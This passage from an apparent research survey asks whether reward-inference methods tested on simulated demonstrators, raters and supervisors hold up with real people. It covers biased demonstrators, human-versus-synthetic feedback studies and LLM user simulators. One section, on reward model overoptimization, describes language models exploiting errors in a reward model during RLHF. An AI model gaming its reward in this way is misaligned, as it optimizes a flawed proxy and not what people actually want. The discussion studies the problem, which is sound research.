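Assigning goals to people produces pairs with known rewards, but only for the assigned tasks and usually in small numbers. The seven participants in Ghosal and colleagues' study each worked with five reward functions, which provided enough data to fit the single number $\beta$. A network that starts with no assumptions about planning needs far more data. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, but this method, like Roth and Malouf's, assumes that people handle probabilities correctly.

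The optimal-start learner doesn't need pairs, but its assumption that people are close to optimal can lead to the wrong reward, as in the example of the student who handed in a paper five days late.

### When the demonstrators change

Even if researchers collect enough pairs, they may then use the trained learner on different people. Shah and colleagues' comparisons give some idea of what might happen, because two of their learners used a planner trained on one demonstrator to interpret all the others. The planner trained on an optimal agent recovered 87.3% of the reward from that agent and between 83% and 88% from the five biased demonstrators without noise, but only 8.5% from the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. The planner trained on the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator recovered 90.7% from that demonstrator and between 71% and 77% from those without noise.

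Overlooking noise was therefore far worse than overlooking a bias or expecting noise that wasn't there. This is likely because a planner trained on perfectly consistent behaviour can't reproduce inconsistent behaviour under any rewards. The result fits Ghosal and colleagues' advice to guess $\beta$ too low rather than too high.

The biases may have looked harmless only because biased demonstrators usually still headed for the best square. In the choice between 2 now and $\theta$ later, a change of bias between training and use is harmful. Suppose Supervised Reward Inference is trained on patient demonstrators and then used by an assistant to serve a myopic one. When the myopic demonstrator chooses the near option, the network estimates $\theta$ at 1.42 instead of 2.39, so the assistant takes the near option too. It therefore earns less than it would have by ignoring the demonstrator, just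 like the learner that explicitly assumed patience. The network has no explicit assumption about discounting, but training it on patient demonstrators has the same effect.

A change in people's goals can also make the network's estimates wrong, even if their biases stay the same. Suppose all the demonstrators are myopic and $\theta$ was 1 in nine out of ten training tasks. The network would estimate $\theta$ at 1.26 after the near option and 1.50 after the far one, and the assistant would always take 2 now. If $\theta$ turns out to be 4 half the time, the assistant would do better by always taking the far option. An experimenter who assigns goals decides how common each goal is in the training data, but doesn't know how common it is in people's own lives.

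Even one person's behavior may change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) argues that people are often still learning to act well while someone collects data on them, like a viewer finding out which films they enjoy. A planner trained on the viewer's early choices could misinterpret later ones.

### Testing the person directly

An assistant could experiment on the person it serves instead of relying on examples from other people. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees which option a user picks each time but not how it turns out. Suppose an option succeeds 60% of the time and the user fails to notice a third of the successes. This user will act exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 40% of the time, if both start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way. The paper proves that the observer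 can never tell the two apart from their choices, and that the same is true of any bias that makes a user misperceive successes and failures at fixed rates.

Confirmation bias is different because its strength depends on what the user already believes. The observer can make an option fail several times in a row and see whether the user gives up on it. Suppose a user expects an option to succeed 95% of the time, as confidently as if they had already tried it 20 times. After 20 forced failures, an unbiased user's estimate drops to just under 50%. At the initial level of trust, a user with confirmation bias might have only a 0.25% chance of registering a failure, and would otherwise mistake it for a success. This user would probably register none of the 20 failures and keep choosing the option. Biechy and colleagues prove that, if the user initially trusts the option enough, a limited number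 of forced failures can make the chance of misclassifying the user as small as required.

This method does not work for the user who overlooks a third of successes but sees every failure, because forced failures look the same to that user as to an unbiased one. The observer also needs a formula for confirmation bias in advance, so the test can only check for a bias that is already known. To run the test, an assistant would have to make the person's choices fail on purpose.

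## Do results from simulated demonstrators hold for people?

Critics can call these tests circular. An experimenter writes a formula for a bias, gives the learner the same formula or a similar one, and finds that the learner recovers the reward. Much of that success comes from the match between the two formulas, and real people may not behave as either one predicts.

Suppose a learner has to estimate how much someone values a reward, before discounting, when it is four days away. It assumes that each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor $\gamma$. It estimates $\gamma$ from choices with known rewards and a one-day delay, then finds the immediate reward the person considers as good as the delayed one, and divides its value by $\gamma^4$. This method would work on every one of ten thousand simulated demonstrators with different values of $\gamma$.

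A hyperbolic discounter with $k = 1$ values a reward one day away at half its full worth, so the learner concludes that $\gamma = 0.5$. But this person values a reward four days away at a fifth of its full worth. If that reward is worth 10, they value it at 2 now, and the learner estimates its full worth as $2/0.5^4 = 32$. One test on a hyperbolic discounter would reveal this error, however many tests on exponential discounters had missed it.

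Crossed designs like Chan and colleagues' are less open to the objection because they deliberately include mismatches between the demonstrator's planner and the learner's. But both planners still come from a list the researchers drew up. Shah and colleagues could not translate the availability heuristic to a grid, for example, so their results don't show how a learner would handle it.

### Parameter recovery in psychology

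Psychologists who fit models to behaviour often run a similar test called *parameter recovery*, which Robert Wilson and Anne Collins recommend in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (2019). The modeller picks parameter values, simulates choices with them, fits the model to those choices and checks whether the estimates match the original values. If they don't, estimates from real people can't be trusted, because the procedure fails even when the model is correct. For example, recovery would fail if a modeller tried to fit both $\beta$ and the scale of the rewards, because choices alone can't distinguish their effects.

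Passing the test is necessary, but it shows only that the modeller could estimate the parameters if people behaved as the model assumes. Wilson and Collins therefore also recommend simulating choices from rival models, to see whether the fitting procedure identifies the one that generated them, and checking whether a model fitted to people's behaviour reproduces it.

A psychologist can use that last check to find out that the model is wrong about people. It would also reveal the learner's error in the discounting example if the data included choices with delays of two and three days, since no single $\gamma$ fits them all. But it often fails for reward inference, because a wrong planner and a wrong reward can together reproduce the behaviour perfectly. Researchers who infer rewards therefore depend on simulations more than psychologists do, and have fewer ways to find out when a simulation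 has misled them.

### A crowd against a perfect rater

To compare simulated and human feedback directly, researchers need a reward function to score both against. They usually use one programmed into a simulated task and describe the task to people. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, did this for a simulated two-legged robot that had to learn to stand, walk or run. Fifty people compared each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. The simulated rater always chose the clip with the higher total reward, so it made none of the errors that researchers sometimes program into such raters.

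The robot received 100 labelled pairs in each of ten rounds, the last at step 190,000 of its training. Each score below is the robot's reward divided by the reward of a robot trained directly on the programmed reward function, so 1 means the two robots did equally well.

| Training steps | Source of feedback | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 190,000 | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
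| Up to 190,000 | Simulated rater | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Simulated rater | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The simulated rater was a good substitute for people until the last round of feedback, but then the results diverged, especially for standing. Metcalf and colleagues think that people found it hard to choose between clips once the robot was nearly doing the task. Alternatively, people may have had a slightly different idea of good standing from the one in the program. The score can't separate these explanations because it treats any departure from the programmed reward as a failure. (The robot that people taught to walk actually ran, with both feet off the ground at one point.)

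The first round allowed a cleaner comparison because people and the simulated rater judged the same clips. After a short period of training, the robot scored higher with people's labels than with the simulated rater's: 0.66 against 0.54 for standing, 0.87 against 0.69 for walking and 1.01 against 0.96 for running. This is surprising, because the simulated rater used the same reward function that determined the score. Perhaps people considered where a clip was heading, as the regret model of the delivery van's judges suggests, while the simulated rater only added up the rewards within the clip. These are averages over ten short training runs, so the difference may also be partly due to chance. But if the effect is real, an error-free simulated rater does not set an upper limit on how useful human feedback can be.

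Taking the majority answer of fifty people also removes much of their random error, though not any bias they share. An assistant learning from one user could not reduce error this way.

### People who rate similar clips differently

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, asked eight people to rate single clips instead of comparing pairs. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target and stay there, and in another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling. Participants chose how many rating levels to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. A standard simulated rater sorts clips into levels by their total reward, so clips with similar totals get similar ratings, but people often gave such clips quite different ratings.

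Despite this, an arm trained on people's ratings did only slightly worse than one trained on simulated ratings. The learning method, R4, probably helped because it uses only the order of the ratings, so it doesn't matter whether someone's levels are evenly spaced. With people's ratings, R4 also did better than an earlier method that fits each level to a fixed range of rewards, averaging −27.7 against −44.6 for the arm (closer to zero is better) and 1,410 against 724 for the hopping robot.

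Kharyal and colleagues also analyse what R4 learns from noisy ratings. R4 fits the average rating a clip would receive, so it can still rank clips correctly if better ones get higher ratings on average. It can therefore tolerate occasional mistakes, but not a bias that systematically makes worse clips look better. A small gap between human and simulated ratings in one task doesn't show that the method would tolerate every human bias.

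It is also unclear whether people's ratings were wrong where they differed from the simulated ones. Kharyal and colleagues suggest that human feedback can capture preferences that the programmed reward leaves out. But they score the results by that same reward, so a learner that captured those preferences would score lower. They also told participants what to look for, such as slow, controlled arm movements, which makes it harder to tell personal preferences from different readings of the instructions.

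Kharyal and colleagues explain why they tested people by citing a one-paragraph survey in a methods paper, Muslimani and Taylor's *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The survey covered 45 studies of learning from preferences, published between 2012 and 2024. Fewer than half tested their methods on anyone other than the authors, and only 41% of those that did included non-experts, so non-experts tried the method in at most about nine studies.

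Muslimani and Taylor then tested their own method, which trains the learner on examples of poor behaviour before anyone gives feedback, with 16 people. It still outperformed a standard method on two simple balancing tasks, and on one of them it did about equally well with human and simulated raters. They chose these tasks because a few dozen comparisons were enough to solve them, so participants never had to judge the subtle differences that may have troubled the raters in Metcalf and colleagues' study.

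### When people take over from a robot

Some robots learn from a supervisor who takes the controls when something goes wrong. Simulated supervisors are commonly programmed to step in when the robot's current action is clearly worse than what a good policy would do. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked this rule against eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm in three tasks, with 24 training runs in total.

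The robot's actions were about as good just before people took over as at other times. The difference was in how the previous few steps had gone. People tended to intervene when the robot had stopped making progress or was losing ground. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore simulate a supervisor who takes over with probability

$$P(\text{take over at step } t) = \begin{cases} p_1 & \text{if } V(s_t) - V(s_{t-k}) < \delta \\ p_0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

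where $V$ is the value of a state to a well-trained robot, $k$ is how many steps the supervisor looks back, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are fitted to how often people intervened. The values of $k$ and $\delta$ that best predicted people's interventions were nine steps and −0.158. Since $\delta$ is negative, a mere standstill isn't enough to trigger the higher probability in this model. The robot's position has to get noticeably worse.

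People's corrections were also far from optimal. For each action, the researchers divided the robot's estimated time to finish after that action by its estimated time after the best available action. This ratio averaged 1.91 when people demonstrated the task from the start and 3.16 when they intervened. About 30% of interventions left the robot further from its goal than before.

Some of this may be due to the measurements. The estimates come from a trained robot that may have favored a different grasp, and the participants controlled only some of the arm's movements. The paper also describes participants as intervening when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were instructed to do this, the finding about progress is weaker evidence of how people naturally supervise a robot.

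The new model predicted interventions better than the alternatives, but not very well:

| Simulated supervisor | Share of its predicted interventions that were real | Share of real interventions that it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Reacts to the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Intervenes at random, as often as people do | 8.4% | 8.4% |

It did much better at comparing learning methods. Four people supervised robots that used six methods on two tasks, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success rate. The progress-based supervisor produced exactly the same ranking, but the other simulated supervisors did not. For example, the one that reacted to the current action favoured a method that copies people's corrections. A method that simply adds corrections to the robot's training data looked better when the interventions were random.

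There are 720 ways to rank six methods, so a perfect match is unlikely to be chance. But two of the methods barely learned from people in the time allowed, so their relative order means little. The simulated supervisor had also been fitted to people doing the same kinds of task. The result is a good reason to doubt rankings from a single, untested simulation. It is weaker evidence about reward inference, because these robots received a reward for finishing the task and did not have to work out what their supervisors wanted.

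### What people believe about the machine

Most simulated raters score a clip only on what happens in it, but real raters also have beliefs about the agent. In a human study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's preferences depend significantly on how capable they think the agent is, and that simple interventions can change those beliefs.

The delivery van shows how this could happen. Suppose one clip ends with the van two moves from its destination but next to a sheep, and another ends with the van eight moves away on an empty road. A rater who assumes the van will drive well from there would value the first position at 49 and the second at 43. A rater who thinks the van has an even chance of hitting the sheep would value the first at only about −0.5. The two raters may therefore prefer different clips, even though they want the same thing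 and saw the same pair.

Even a simulated rater that judges by regret would miss this, because regret is calculated as if the van acts optimally after the clip ends. The paper's simulations suggest that raters often shouldn't make that assumption. Its theory gives an upper bound on how much worse the final policy can be, which depends on how far raters' beliefs are from an ideal set. An experimenter could easily program a rater with such beliefs, but would first have to know that they matter.

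### Simulated judges for language models

The same method has become common in training language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits a reward model to people's choices between answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that it scores highly. If training goes too far, the language model starts to exploit mistakes in the reward model. To measure this, researchers need to know how good the answers really are, and collecting new human judgements at every stage is expensive.

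Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton dealt with this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by treating one large reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from the labels. The researchers then selected answers that scored well on a smaller model and checked them with the gold one. The gold score rose at first and then fell. When they generated many answers and picked the one with the highest score, the gold score roughly followed

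$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the selection has moved from the language model's usual answers, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the smaller reward model. The gold score therefore peaks at $d = a/2b$.

Here the gold model serves as $\theta^*$, and the experiment is a good way to study how errors in a copy grow under optimization. But the gold model was itself trained on people's judgements. If those people preferred, say, long answers to correct ones, the gold model may have learned that preference, and the experiment would not have counted it as an error when a smaller model reproduced it.

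*AlpacaFarm* (2023), by Yann Dubois, Xuechen Li and colleagues, replaced human judges with prompted language models and compared the results with those from people. Both kinds of feedback ranked training methods in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98. To make the simulated feedback behave like human feedback, the researchers used several different simulated judges and reversed a quarter of their answers at random. As with the robot supervisors, these imperfections made the simulation more useful, because a single consistent judge did not reproduce the decline that sets in when a model trains for too long on human feedback.

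More recent work simulates judges with specific biases. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses questions such as the Linda problem. Most people who read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, say she is more likely to be a bank teller *and* a feminist than a bank teller. This is impossible because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

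The paper takes its correct answers from two datasets. One has an answer key for 205 multiple-choice questions. The other has about 30,000 test cases with a measure of how biased each option is, and the researchers treated the least biased option as correct. They simulated all the human annotators, marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one.

On the larger dataset, a model trained in the usual way on these labels gave the correct answer only 1.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% before the training. The paper's method, which lowers $\beta$ for labels that look biased, reached 67.6%. Changing $\beta$ for all labels at once did not help, because when a question has three labels for the biased answer and one for the correct answer, the biased answer gets the higher reward at any fixed $\beta$, and training then pushes the model towards it. The correct answer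 gets the higher reward only if its label has more than three times the $\beta$ of each biased label. With five biased labels for each correct one, which raises that threshold to five times, the method's accuracy fell to 53.5%.

The circularity objection applies strongly to this experiment. On the smaller dataset, one language model selected the biased answers and another detected them 98% of the time. On the larger dataset, the benefit depended heavily on detection. Results improved by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the detector recognised at least 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. The method works for mistakes that a language model can recognise, but a real annotator's mistakes may be harder to detect.

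An answer key is also more convincing for some biases than for others. The right answer to the Linda problem follows from logic, but marking strong loss aversion as an error would require a judgement about what people ought to want, such as how much they should dislike losing \$10.

### Could a language model play the person?

Language models can simulate people as more rational than they are, although having read millions of conversations might make the models more realistic demonstrators than hand-written formulas. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked several leading models of the time to predict or simulate people's choices between gambles, and compared the answers with a large set of real choices. The models' answers followed the higher average payoff more closely than people's choices did.

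The same models inferred other people's preferences much as human observers did, because people also tend to assume that others act rationally. A person simulated by such a model could therefore convince an onlooker and still make too few mistakes. Newer models may do better, and language models are not always too rational. Before any training on biased labels, the model in the cognitive bias experiment chose the least biased option less than half of the time.

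Training a model to be a helpful assistant also makes it a less realistic user. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe such models as too agreeable and too alike. They instead trained models to imitate people, using 21.4 million interactions from 62 datasets. In a test of how users react to an assistant, their model scored 93.2, while real users scored 93.5.

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for writing replies that another language model could not distinguish from a particular user's real ones. They then showed people the user's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. People picked the simulated reply 57% of the time in chats with an assistant and 50% of the time in Reddit discussions. People would pick a perfect imitation 50% of the time, so the chat result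 suggests the simulated replies fitted their idea of the user slightly better than the user's own replies did.

Neither test shows whether the simulator has a known reward function. Even if a model imitated the student perfectly, including the optimistic forecasts, $\theta^*$ would be as hard to find as it was with the student.

A researcher could assign a reward, for example by telling the model to act as a student who wants to finish 16 days early, but would not know whether the model's behaviour reflected the instruction. The same problem arises with human subjects. A demonstrator built from the Bellman equation avoids it because the program calculates its actions from the assigned reward.

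These simulators may also learn the wrong relationship between goals and behaviour. Many of the conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected had no description of the speakers, so a language model wrote one, including the speaker's goal, from the first 60% of the conversation. The model was therefore inferring goals from behaviour, which is the kind of inference that a simulated demonstrator is supposed to test. If it treats mistakes as intentions, it will describe students who finish late as wanting to finish late. A simulator trained on those descriptions would learn that students who want to finish early do so, and it would show no planning fallacy when asked to play one.

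Hong and colleagues' cloned Lunar Lander pilot avoided part of this difficulty because it learned to fly from people and the game set its goal. The same approach could work with language models trained on the behavior of people pursuing assigned goals, but researchers would need to know that those people had adopted the goals.

### Why a failure in simulation still counts

If a learner cannot recover the reward of a simulated demonstrator with one simple, known bias, there is no reason to trust it with people. People probably have that bias or a similar one, along with others that nobody has described, and the learner will have less information about people than about the simulated demonstrator. Anyone who still wants to use it with people would need to explain why they would be easier to interpret than the simulation.

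A method that fails on simulated demonstrators may still work for people, because the simulated bias may be more extreme than any that people have, or people's biases may partly cancel out. Metcalf and colleagues' first round suggests that human feedback can be more useful than a perfect rater's. The ranking of robot-learning methods also depended on the simulated supervisor, so a method that fails with one supervisor might do well with a more realistic one. A failure is therefore more serious if it occurs under several plausible models of people, at degrees of bias that psychologists have observed.

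Simulations give stronger evidence when they refute a general claim, because a single counterexample is enough and it does not have to resemble a real person. Shah and colleagues' jointly trained network predicted behaviour best but inferred almost worthless rewards, which shows that the learner that best predicts behaviour has not always found the best reward. Chan and colleagues likewise showed that a rational demonstrator is not always the most informative one. Neither result depends on how people behave, but the size of each effect does. Measuring how much a bias harms inference in random MDPs therefore does not show how much it would harm inference about a student.

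Researchers can also test a simulation's predictions on people. If one learner recovers rewards better than another in simulation, an experimenter can assign goals to a small group of people and check whether the same learner does better. This study would need far fewer participants than developing the learners on people from the start, and if the other learner did better, that would show that the simulation had left out something important. *AlpacaFarm* and *Q-OIL* both compared rankings from their simulations with rankings from people, but neither scored rewards inferred from people against goals that those people had been assigned.
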